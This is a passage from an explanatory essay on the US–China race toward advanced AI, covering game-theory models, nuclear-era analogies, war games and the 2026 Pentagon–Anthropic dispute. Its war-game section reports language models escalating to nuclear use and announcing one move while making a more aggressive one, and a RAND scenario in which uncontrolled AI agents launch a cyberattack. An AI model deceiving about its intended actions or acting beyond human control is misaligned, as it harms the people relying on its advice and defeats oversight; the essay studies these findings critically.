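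The problem gets worse if a country thinks it is more careful than its rival. Suppose it gives its own AGI an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's a 70% chance. If a catastrophe means a loss of 20, going first reduces the expected loss by 2, which is more than the cost of deployment, so the country would want to go first even if the prize were worthless. Aschenbrenner's safety argument for racing has this form, and a Chinese official could make the same argument about America.

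Sharing the prize would give both countries less reason to hurry, and in Tan's model they would have none if the loser received half. In the worked example, raising the value of second place from 2 to 8 would reduce the boundaries from 3 and 12 to 0.75 and 3. But a country with a decisive advantage could break its promise to share, and the loser could do little about it.

The loser of the race might also get some of the benefits even if the winner hasn't promised to share them. If Chinese companies stay only months behind American ones, second place is worth more than winner-takes-all models assume.

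### When rivals can respond to each other

Many of these models treat racing as a decision that countries make once. In another version of their model, Abraham and colleagues let the two countries choose whether to race in each of a series of rounds. AGI may or may not arrive in a given round, and until it does, both countries benefit from ordinary progress in AI. They could agree to hold back on the condition that if either cheats, both will race in every later round.

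Suppose c is 1, which would make a single round a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose also that in each round without AGI, a country earns 1 if both hold back, 0.5 if both race, and 1.5 if it races alone. By the RAND formula, the agreement would survive if AGI had a 10% chance of arriving in each round, but not if the chance were above about 45%. A country that cheats makes a quick gain but gives up the benefits of future cooperation, which are worth less when the race is nearly over. An agreement would be easiest to keep while AGI seemed far away. If both countries knew exactly when AGI would arrive, they might not cooperate at all, because neither would hold back in the last round, so neither would have much reason to in the round before.

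This kind of agreement works only if countries can detect cheating. Rivals also may not learn to cooperate just because they meet repeatedly, since in Root's model repetition makes the competition worse.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances steadily. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Only racing is stable when this risk is low, only "pacing" is stable when it is high, and both are possible in between. The worked example shows much the same pattern, although its model is very different. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

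A leader could find pacing hard to accept. The leader stops at a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle and waits for that research or its rival to catch up, while the firm that is behind keeps racing until it draws level. People in Washington who believe a lead will be decisive would probably not want to give it up this way. Faster safety research makes pacing more attractive, but in this model it cannot rule out a race.

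Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest progress for a while, as American companies already do, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In the older model by Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, knowing more about rivals can increase the danger. Teams in that model make one choice and cannot respond to each other, so they use information mainly to decide how much safety to sacrifice. When players can respond, openness can also deter cheating.

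Tan suggests that the effect of openness may change during the race. Inspections that prove a rival is years from AGI would allow the leader to slow down, but inspections that prove one is about to succeed might provoke a last-minute sprint.

### Who decides, and what do they believe?

The models of competition between countries treat each country as a single decision-maker. But companies build the most capable AI, and their owners would receive much of the gain from winning, while the rest of the world would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms care about a disaster only because it would end their profits, and they would find it easier to slow down if they also cared about harm to others. Roussel and colleagues point out that governments also have rivals at home. An American president facing an election may prefer an immediate, visible success to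 long-term safety.

People within a country may disagree about whether an outcome is good. Most citizens would consider it a disaster if a few people used superintelligence to take over their country, but the people who expected to be in charge might not. If those people decide whether to race, a model based on the national interest could badly underestimate how much they want to win.

Katja Grace, who studies AI risk, argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) that going fast is not clearly good for companies and governments, even from a selfish point of view. The speed at which they are moving does not prove that racing is in their interest, because they could be in a trust dilemma and have settled into the worse of its two stable outcomes, or they could be wrong about the payoffs.

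The chance of a catastrophe is the most important number in the models and the hardest to measure. Tan acknowledges that nobody can observe the cost of a catastrophe or the chance that an AGI will be safe. According to the LessWrong essay, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that it is "not zero". In the essay's model, the difference between 1% and 10% could determine whether an agreement is possible.

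Governments act on what they believe about c and on what they think their rivals believe. In the worked example, suppose Washington puts c at 4 and Beijing puts it at 2. Beijing will race whatever Washington does, so Washington's best reply is to race as well, even though it would prefer mutual restraint. Official warnings about losing control of AI matter partly because they can change these beliefs, even when they don't change any law.

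Two governments might race even if they agreed about the danger. Suppose both put c at 4, but each thinks there is a 40% chance that the other puts it at 2 and will race regardless. Each needs to be 67% confident that the other will hold back before doing so itself, but can be at most 60% confident, so both race.

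## What past weapons races show

A government's decision to race depends on what it believes about its rivals. The history of nuclear weapons shows how accurate such beliefs have been and how governments acted on them. That history includes a period when only one country had the new weapon, two races against rivals who turned out to be behind, and several debates about whether to bomb a rival's programme.

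### The American nuclear monopoly

Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* dates the American nuclear monopoly from the first US test, on 16 July 1945, to the first Soviet test, on 29 August 1949. Truman expected the monopoly to bring a great geopolitical advantage, according to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*.

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb brought little influence over the Soviet Union. Secretary of State James Byrnes went to a conference in London in September 1945 hoping that the bomb would make the Soviets more accommodating, but their foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about it and conceded little. When Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948, Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain. Planes of this type had bombed Hiroshima, though the ones he sent were not equipped for atomic bombs. The blockade lasted another ten months, until an airlift had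 shown that the city could survive it. Stalin also tightened his hold on Eastern Europe during these years. The monopoly may have deterred him from attacking Western Europe, but nobody knows whether he wanted to.

One reason for the poor results is that the United States had very few bombs. In early 1947 it probably had parts for seven, none of them fully assembled, and by mid-1948 it had about 50. The Soviet army had a little over three million soldiers, about twice as many as the American army. Even in April 1950, when the American arsenal was much larger, *NSC 68*, a secret National Security Council review of strategy, predicted that in a war the United States and its allies could deliver a powerful atomic blow but would then have to fight delaying actions while they built up their forces. It also stated that the country was "not prepared to threaten the use of our present atomic superiority"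 to force the Soviets into agreements.

Secrecy made it harder to judge what the atomic bomb could do. Senator Brien McMahon complained in 1949 that only a few officials knew whether the United States had five bombs, 50 or 500, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010). According to CrimeReads, Truman said after a briefing on new tests that if "Stalin and his boys" could see one of the bombs, there would be no question of another war.

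The Soviet Union ended the American nuclear monopoly through both espionage and its own industrial work. The physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies passed on the design of the American plutonium bomb, which the first Soviet bomb closely copied, but Soviet engineers still had to find uranium and build reactors and processing plants. In July 1949 the CIA considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one eight weeks later.

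The historian Niall Ferguson compares the current American lead in AI to the four years when only the United States had the atomic bomb. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson 2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that others would match Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability, within six to 18 months. An AI monopoly could well be shorter than the nuclear one, because a thief who copies a finished model needs only enough chips to run it. But AI that speeds up AI research can help design its successor, which an atomic bomb could not, so four years alone with such AI could be worth far more than four years with a few dozen bombs. The nuclear case is good evidence that sole possession does not automatically bring domination, but much weaker evidence about a technology that helps its owner extend the lead.

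Ferguson also emphasises Truman's restraint and sees much less of it in Washington today. A more ruthless government might have gained more from the atomic monopoly, though *NSC 68* suggests it would have struggled to win quickly.

### The fear of a German bomb

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in 1938, and many of the scientists who pressed for an American bomb had fled the Nazis and had good reason to worry about a German one. In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". He had no access to intelligence about the German programme, so he assumed that German scientists were as capable as his own and would reach the same conclusions.

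That same month, Hitler decided against a crash programme. His armaments chief, Albert Speer, and the physicists working on the project thought a bomb would take three to four years, too long to affect the war, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022). The Germans also thought it very unlikely that anyone else would succeed. Both countries understood the basic physics but disagreed about how hard the engineering would be.

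Evidence of the German decision changed American policy very little. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German work was not leading to a bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he could not accept this as final while there was any real possibility it was wrong. That November, an Allied team that had searched captured laboratories found that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon, but Groves was still not entirely convinced. By then the project was preparing a weapon for use against Japan. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave Los Alamos once it was clear that there was no German bomb to race against.

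The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists accepts that the scientists were right to press for a bomb given what they knew in 1942, but argues that better intelligence could have reduced the need for one, freed resources for the rest of the war and delayed the Soviet bomb, which relied on American secrets. This seems fair, and the decision to start is easier to defend than Groves's later demand for near certainty before he would stop worrying.

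An American who expects superintelligence soon may assume that Beijing does too, much as Compton wrongly assumed that Berlin shared his expectations about the bomb. The public evidence suggests that the Chinese government may not expect it. Chinese AI is also easier to learn about than wartime German physics was, because Chinese companies publish many of their models. However, the need for large facilities may be less reassuring now. As the Manhattan Project grew, its leaders could see that a bomb required enormous factories, which Germany would have struggled to build or hide. AI needs large data centres, but a better algorithm could make it much more capable without any new construction.

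### The missile gap

The Soviet Union announced its first successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October. Many Americans concluded that their country was falling dangerously behind, and they called this the "missile gap".

The CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970) contains the official estimates of Soviet missile strength. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, by Bird and Bird, compares the armed services' own estimates. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961) includes a late dissent from the Air Force. Day's *Of myths and missiles* gives the true number of Soviet missiles.

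| When and by whom | Soviet ICBMs or launchers in mid-1961 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957, joint estimate | Up to 500, at some point from mid-1960 to mid-1961 | CIA |
| February 1960, joint estimate | 140–200 | CIA |
| 1960, Air Force | About 200 | Bird and Bird |
| 1960, Army and Navy | About 50 | Bird and Bird |
| September 1961, Air Force dissent | About 50 | State Department |
| September 1961, joint estimate | 10–25 | CIA |
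| Actual number | 4 | Day |

The United States had about 40 ICBMs at the time, so there was a gap of ten to one in its own favour.

American analysts understood the Soviet missile fairly well because they could monitor its test flights, but they had very little evidence of how many the Soviets were building or where they were putting them. In a draft briefing from February 1961, a senior CIA official wrote that the agency would have preferred not to estimate numbers at all but felt the threat was too serious to leave the question open. The analysts also reasoned, correctly, that a lack of evidence for missile sites did not mean there were none, but this let them keep predicting a large force without finding one. The first Soviet missile was in fact so unwieldy that Moscow deployed only a few while it worked on better ones.

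Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the mistake by boasting of mass production. American interests did too. The Air Force, which stood to gain most from a missile build-up, made the highest estimates, and Democrats used the supposed gap against President Eisenhower. John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960, and Day shows that he still had access to better information than the public, since the CIA's director briefed him in July. British analysts estimated the ICBM force more accurately from much the same raw intelligence, so bad assumptions must have contributed to the American error.

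The first fully successful spy satellite, in August 1960, took more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights combined. By September 1961, satellite coverage was sufficient to rule out a large hidden force, but the United States had already started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes.

AI presents a similar problem, because companies keep some of their best models secret. Satellites would help less this time, because they can show the size of a data centre but not whether its chips are running a chatbot or designing a weapon. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports a warning by the AI expert Missy Cummings that advances in AI are fairly easy to fake, so countries might spend heavily to match abilities their rivals don't have. An "AI gap" might therefore take longer to disprove than the missile gap did.

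### Plans to strike the Soviet Union and China

After 1945, the idea of attacking the Soviet Union before it could threaten the United States became widespread among American planners. The historian Gentile writes that they often advocated it in cryptic terms because striking first went against a powerful national ideal. In August 1950, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews openly called for a war to secure peace, and the government disowned his speech.

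*NSC 68* listed war as one of four courses of action and rejected it. An atomic attack might not have made Moscow surrender, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Europe in response. Most Americans would also have considered an unprovoked attack wrong.

Washington came closer to striking China's nuclear programme. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reconstructs the debate from declassified records. According to one of his officials, Kennedy wondered aloud about sending "an anonymous airplane" to destroy China's few nuclear facilities. His administration asked the Soviets to join in action against the programme. After Khrushchev refused, it drew up plans for air attacks and considered a raid by commandos from Taiwan.

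Some U.S. officials were very frightened of China getting the bomb. A Defense Department paper quoted in The Irish Times' *Military action to curb China's power debated* warned that once it did, any serious conflict with China could mean 100 million deaths. In 1964 the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, wrote "I'm for this" on a memo about a possible strike, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*.

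President Johnson decided against attacking China's nuclear facilities. A State Department analyst, Robert Johnson, had argued in late 1963 that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in East Asia and that attacking without Soviet support would do serious political damage. The president also wanted to avoid a confrontation during an election campaign. China tested its bomb on 16 October 1964, less than three weeks before the vote.

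The test also showed that bombing only China's suspected plutonium plants might have left its first bomb untouched. American analysts had assumed that the bomb would use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium. After the test, the administration looked for ways to slow China's programme with trade controls, much as Washington now uses controls on chips to slow China's AI development.

Attacking an AI project would be harder than attacking an early nuclear programme in several ways. China had no nuclear weapons before October 1964, whereas both leading AI powers have them now. A nuclear programme depends on material that a bomb can destroy or bury, but a company can store copies of a model in many places. The targets would also belong mostly to private firms with civilian customers, some of them in neutral countries. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, came before the first nuclear power station,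 which followed only in 1951.

The incentive to attack might be greater too. Robert Johnson was calm about a small Chinese arsenal because the United States would still have a far larger one. His reasoning would not apply to an AI that could disarm its owner's rivals.

### Osirak and weaker targets

States have been more willing to attack when the target was weak. On 7 June 1981 Israeli jets destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Israel feared would produce plutonium for bombs. Iraq had no nuclear weapons and was already at war with Iran, so it could do little in return.

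It is still unclear whether Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor worked. The raid destroyed the reactor, but the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that Iraq had not fully committed to building a bomb before the attack, and that the attack led Saddam Hussein to begin a larger, secret programme based on enriched uranium. Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended that programme. Israel's destruction of a Syrian reactor in 2007 turned out better for Israel, since Syria is not known to have built another.

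Osirak was a single building that Iraq could not quickly replace, but an AI company that lost a data centre could move its work to another. The company's government might also respond as Saddam did, by taking over the project and hiding it.

### Copeland's theory of declining powers

In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), the political scientist Dale Copeland argues that the states that start major wars are usually strong ones that expect to decline. Leaders who expect a deep decline that they cannot prevent may prefer to fight while they can still win. His best-known example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared that Russia would soon be too strong to defeat, though historians still disagree about how much this fear mattered.

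The number of great powers also affects the risk. When there are several, a declining state has to be much stronger than each of the others to risk attacking, because it may have to fight more than one. When there are only two, it may attack even if they are equally strong. The contest between the United States and China is closer to the two-power case.

The United States did not attack during its nuclear monopoly, although it knew that it would lose its advantage. This is compatible with the theory, because a government that thinks it can recover has less reason to risk war. *NSC 68* described the Western economies as far superior to the Soviet one and proposed a military build-up to reverse the trend. The theory is therefore more worrying for AI if the country that is behind believes that the gap will keep growing whatever it does.

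Nuclear weapons should make such a gamble much less attractive than it was in 1914, but they do not rule it out. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a government might do so again to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. The first move might not look like an attack on AI. In a speculative scenario, Ferguson suggests that China could challenge control of Taiwan's chip supply without bombing anything, by claiming the right to collect customs duties on the island's imports.

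### How much a few cases can support

A single case can disprove a universal rule. The American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 refutes the claim that whoever alone has a revolutionary weapon will dominate, and Israel's strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor refutes the claim that states never attack to stop a rival's programme. Estimating how often such things happen takes many more cases. If governments tempted to attack a large rival's programme did so 30% of the time, there would still be a 49% chance of no attack in two independent cases. American restraint towards the Soviet Union and China is therefore compatible with a high risk of attack.

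The lesson also depends on which cases are chosen. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists picked the German bomb and the missile gap because both fears were mistaken. Someone who wanted to warn against complacency could pick the first Soviet bomb, which arrived almost four years before the date the CIA considered most likely. Together, these cases give a government good reason to distrust its estimate of a rival, but no basis for judging whether that estimate is too high or too low.

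## War games and simulated crises

No government has yet faced a rival on the verge of AGI, so researchers use games to study what officials might do in that position. In some games, people play officials who advise a president during a crisis. In others, AI models play the leaders of rival states, and people only write the rules and read the results. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the Hoover Institution's war games at Stanford, said in an interview with the institution that a war game needs human players, rules, consequences and an immersive scenario. A contest between AI models doesn't meet her definition, and it mainly provides evidence about AI models.

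### Advising the president about AGI

In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercise series, 10 to 16 people play the president's senior national security advisers, and a facilitator presents them with a crisis in two turns. According to *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), RAND chooses players for their careers, institutional experience and knowledge. Each exercise takes two hours and requires no preparation, so RAND can repeat a scenario with different groups.

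*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. In the first turn, US intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold that it considers AGI and asks for government support.

Players who thought AGI would give its first owner an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which the government could carry out only by bypassing its usual procedures. Beliefs about this advantage also affected how seriously players considered steps that would help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or counter China's, while those who emphasised safety were willing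 to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing.

These players all had the same briefing, so their disagreement came from what they already believed about AGI. They even disagreed about how much time they had, because they defined AGI differently. Many wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether a rival's AGI would bring a lasting advantage. That may be impossible, since RAND's own economic model suggests no test score marks the point at which a lead becomes decisive.

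RAND did not assign the players' beliefs at random, so a general distrust of China might explain both a player's belief in a first-mover advantage and their preference for an aggressive response. A better test would give half the groups convincing intelligence that rivals could match any AGI within months. Nobody played China, and its crash programme was scripted, so the exercise also could not show how Beijing would respond to American restraint.

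In RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, which it ran four times, the government struggles to trace a massive cyberattack. Players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI acting on its own. In the second turn, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. In a similar crisis, a government in an AI race might mistake an accident for an attack by its rival. Players also realised that the United States had no detailed plan for finding compromised systems and shutting them down.

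Girven, who has written about this series of exercises for RAND's AGI team, describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness".

### Games with an opponent

In Intelligence Rising, a game that academics have been developing since 2019, people play government leaders and company executives. A race usually develops between the companies, which emphasise safety to governments but often neglect it internally. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that governments in the game that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying its AI. This is some evidence against the fifth claim in the argument for racing, that rivals could not or would not stop the leader by force. However, players may be more willing to attack than real governments, because nobody dies and they may want to see what happens.

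The Hoover Institution studied how people use AI advice in a simulated crisis over Taiwan. The game ran from August 2023 to November 2024, according to its archive entry, *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024*, by Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas. Players from government, the armed forces, industry and universities had to decide how best to use a new AI tool as tension rose between China and the United States.

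*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared national security experts with language models in a simulated US–China crisis. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed, according to *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Similarly, when the US military first tried replacing human players with computer models, play became more "rational" but involved more use of nuclear weapons, *Human vs. Machine* notes.

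Some exercises combine people and AI. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative American think tank, recruited 15 people with policy, political and defence backgrounds for Azure Dragon, a game about a war over Taiwan. It then ran AI simulations and concluded that a limited nuclear war could grow out of intense conventional fighting. It called for urgent preparations, but its finding doesn't show that such a war is likely.

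In the National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), 15 NATO defence attachés and senior officers faced ChatGPT playing Russia in a simulated crisis. The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform, with a naval escort, anchored in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. ChatGPT's behaviour depended partly on a prompt that the institute had written.

### AI models in a nuclear crisis

In the best-known early experiment with AI players, in 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera, Schneider and colleagues put five language models in charge of fictional states. OODA Loop's *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* names them as GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-Base, Claude 2 and Llama-2 Chat. Almost all tended to escalate, sometimes as far as launching nuclear weapons. "It's almost like the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation," Schneider said later. The Decoder reports that her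 team suspects the training data is the cause, because authors write far more about conflicts than about crises that ended quietly.

Those models are now several generations old. Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, tested newer ones in 2026: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. In 21 games totalling 329 turns, each model led one of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One state had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a much larger army.

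Both players moved at the same time. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then announced its intended move and separately chose its actual move. It had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

In 20 of the 21 games (95%), at least one side reached the level Payne classes as tactical nuclear use, and in 16 (76%) at least one side threatened strategic nuclear strikes or went further. The table gives the results for each model, which played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself. Because the model led both sides in the game against its copy, the first four rows count that game twice and the two rows on wins exclude it.

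| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached "tactical use" or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached "strategic threat" or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% (both by accident) |
| Actions that matched announcements | 72% | 50% | 75% |
| Wins in games without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins in games with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

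Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear moves, and after 18% of those at the "tactical use" level or above. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession, even a symbolic one. The mildest action any model took was to return forces to their starting positions, which accounted for 6.9% of actions.

Of the models, GPT-5.2 changed the most when a game had a deadline. Without one, it reached "tactical use" in only one of six appearances and lost every game against another model. It reached that level in all eight of its appearances with a deadline, and usually won. A safety test that used only open-ended crises could therefore have made it look much more restrained than it was.

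People may differ less from these models than the results suggest. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) discusses surveys in which a substantial share of respondents supported using nuclear weapons against Iranian civilians to shorten a hypothetical ground war that the United States would win anyway. Like the models, the respondents did not carry a president's responsibility.

### How Payne coded threats and deception

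Payne gave each option a number, hidden from the models, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. He counts 450, a limited nuclear strike, and everything above it as nuclear use. But 850 and 950 are only threats to attack cities, and in one game Claude's reasoning described an 850 as "staying below actual nuclear use". Players made only three such threats before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, so counting them as use probably has little effect on the 95% figure, though it could matter more for the individual models' rates.

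He measured deception by comparing what a model announced with what it did, counting the two as matching if they were within 50 points of each other. By this measure, Claude was more deceptive when the stakes were high. Its actions matched its announcements 84% of the time below 200 points, but exceeded them 70% of the time between 200 and 500.

The scale may exaggerate this pattern, because most conventional options are ten points apart while most nuclear ones are 75 to 150 points apart. If Payne used the same 50-point rule throughout, a model that announced small border incursions (50) and then struck deep inside enemy territory (90) would count as honest. One that announced a nuclear test (250) and then threatened the enemy's forces with nuclear weapons (350) would count as deceptive, although it had moved only one step up the scale.

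Accidents also complicate the measure. To imitate the confusion of war, the software sometimes raised a nuclear-level choice by one to three steps. In one game, GPT-5.2 announced and chose an expanded nuclear campaign, but an accident turned it into all-out war. Payne lists the announcement as 725 and the action as 1,000, and presents the episode as an example of GPT-5.2 exploiting its reputation for restraint.

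The timing also makes it hard to draw lessons about deterrence. According to Payne, players saw an opponent's announcement only after both had moved. A threat could therefore influence the next turn but not the current one, whereas a real government usually threatens before acting, to give its rival time to back down.

### Do the games measure the models or the rules?

Payne's rules rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that chose the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to how much more aggressive it was, and a lead of five points won the game. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, but the score did not count deaths. GPT-5.2's losses therefore show that restraint fails under these rules, but they do not show that it would fail in a real crisis.

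The prompts also encouraged escalation. One scenario included the warning that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate", which is close to what a government might believe about a decisive lead in AI. In this scenario, Gemini chose all-out nuclear war on the fourth turn, the only time a model did so deliberately. Claude was more sceptical of the warning and pointed to gaps in the intelligence.

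In scenarios about a rising power and a declining one, the models wrote about a closing window of opportunity. Payne counts this as support for the theory that shifts in power cause wars. But Claude wrote that it was following an instruction that "this opportunity may not come again", and a model repeating its instructions is weak evidence for a theory about states.

*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, an online critique of the study, focuses on the simulated accidents, which could only make an action more aggressive. Real accidents can also reduce violence, for example when a unit never receives its orders. The 46 simulated accidents caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars, and the critic objects that Payne's totals include these moves as if the models had chosen them.

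*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) presents the most useful challenge, an experiment with different rules. AI models led two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. They could write their own moves instead of choosing from a list, and they set their own goals. They avoided war, even after the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers instead gave that side the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

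League and Dawson of Lawrence Livermore ran each version only a few times. They cannot say whether their results differ from Payne's because of the goals or the free choice of moves. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, changing each factor separately. Until someone does this, nobody can say how much of the escalation comes from the models rather than the game.

Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who both work on nuclear war games, have a more basic objection. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), they argue that war games are a way of studying human judgement, so treating a contest between language models as one is a "category error". They aren't surprised that the models escalate. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence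 depends on it. The private discussions in which officials express doubts rarely become training data.

Payne anticipates the objection that his Cold War setting primed the models. He replies that the models needed a recognisable situation, that each played both sides, and that the three behaved very differently with the same prompts. Those differences are good evidence that the models have different tendencies, but they don't explain why nuclear use was so common overall, because all three played under the same rules and GPT-5.2's behaviour changed drastically with the scenario. Even the effect of deadlines is uncertain because, as Payne acknowledges, the scenarios with deadlines also tended to have higher stakes.

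Another objection is that no leader would let AI decide on a nuclear launch. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) points out that US law calls for human control of nuclear decisions, and that Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed on the same principle in 2024. Payne agrees in *Shall we play a game?* (2026) that "No one's handing nuclear codes to ChatGPT", but he expects AI to advise human strategists. He told New Scientist that AI "may shape the perceptions and timelines" on which leaders act, according to Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em*.

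According to AI Frontiers, leaders are unlikely to follow such advice against their own judgement, but under time pressure they tend to settle on the first ideas they hear. An AI adviser would often be the fastest source of ideas, and militaries already use AI to prepare options in conventional war.

### What games can and cannot show

Games are good at showing how players' beliefs affect their choices. Two Moonshots suggests that an official's view of first-mover advantage could matter as much as the intelligence about China. Games can also show players which options they lack, such as the plan that the Robot Insurgency players wished they had. Panda and Reddie value the discussion afterwards, when players explain their reasoning and may realise that they dismissed intelligence too quickly.

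With AI players, planners can run hundreds of games in hours, which could help them find dangerous situations that a few human games would miss. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues for using AI to explore possibilities like this, but warns that great strategic disasters often come from overconfidence in simple models of war. Running more games also doesn't remove a bias that every game shares. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever else had happened. A model playing Beijing in an AI race might repeat what American analysts have written about China.

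Neither kind of game can show how likely a war is. The designers choose the crisis, so the games don't measure how often such crises happen. League and Dawson also note that games encourage action more than reality does. Even if nuclear use would follow in 95% of real crises like Payne's, the risk of nuclear use would be about 1% a year if such a crisis happened once a century on average, and about 0.01% a year if it happened once every 10,000 years.

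The results resemble those of the formal models. In the RAND model of a race to AGI, countries weigh the perceived benefit of being first against the perceived risks, and the Two Moonshots players divided over much the same trade-off. Root found that the possibility of a preemptive strike makes competition worse, and governments in Intelligence Rising sometimes attack the leader. GPT-5.2's behaviour near deadlines also fits the prediction that cooperation breaks down when players know which round is the last. But similar results are not independent confirmation if the designers built in similar assumptions. Payne's scoring rules, for instance, reward escalation in much the same way that the formal models reward racing when a catastrophe would do little harm.

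## The case of a company or small group holding the lead

A country could win the race to superior AI while one company or a few officials held the decisive power. The sixth claim in the argument for racing is that the winner would control its AI and use its power acceptably. The best-documented evidence comes from the 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over who could limit the military's use of Claude.

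### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with Anthropic. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes in detail what followed. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person in control.

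In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended them in emails, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with information about Americans. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

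Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but he gave the company three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the second implies that the government needs a product the first implies is too dangerous to use.

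Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, but gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. Within hours OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in OpenAI's agreement were "safety theater". Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told his staff that he was trying to "save" Anthropic. Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* reports that some customers deleted ChatGPT in protest and that Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US store.

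The break was less complete than the announcements suggested. The war on Iran began the next day, and US forces kept using Claude through Maven. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk, Emil Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and said "we are very close here".

### Why Mythos made exclusion costly

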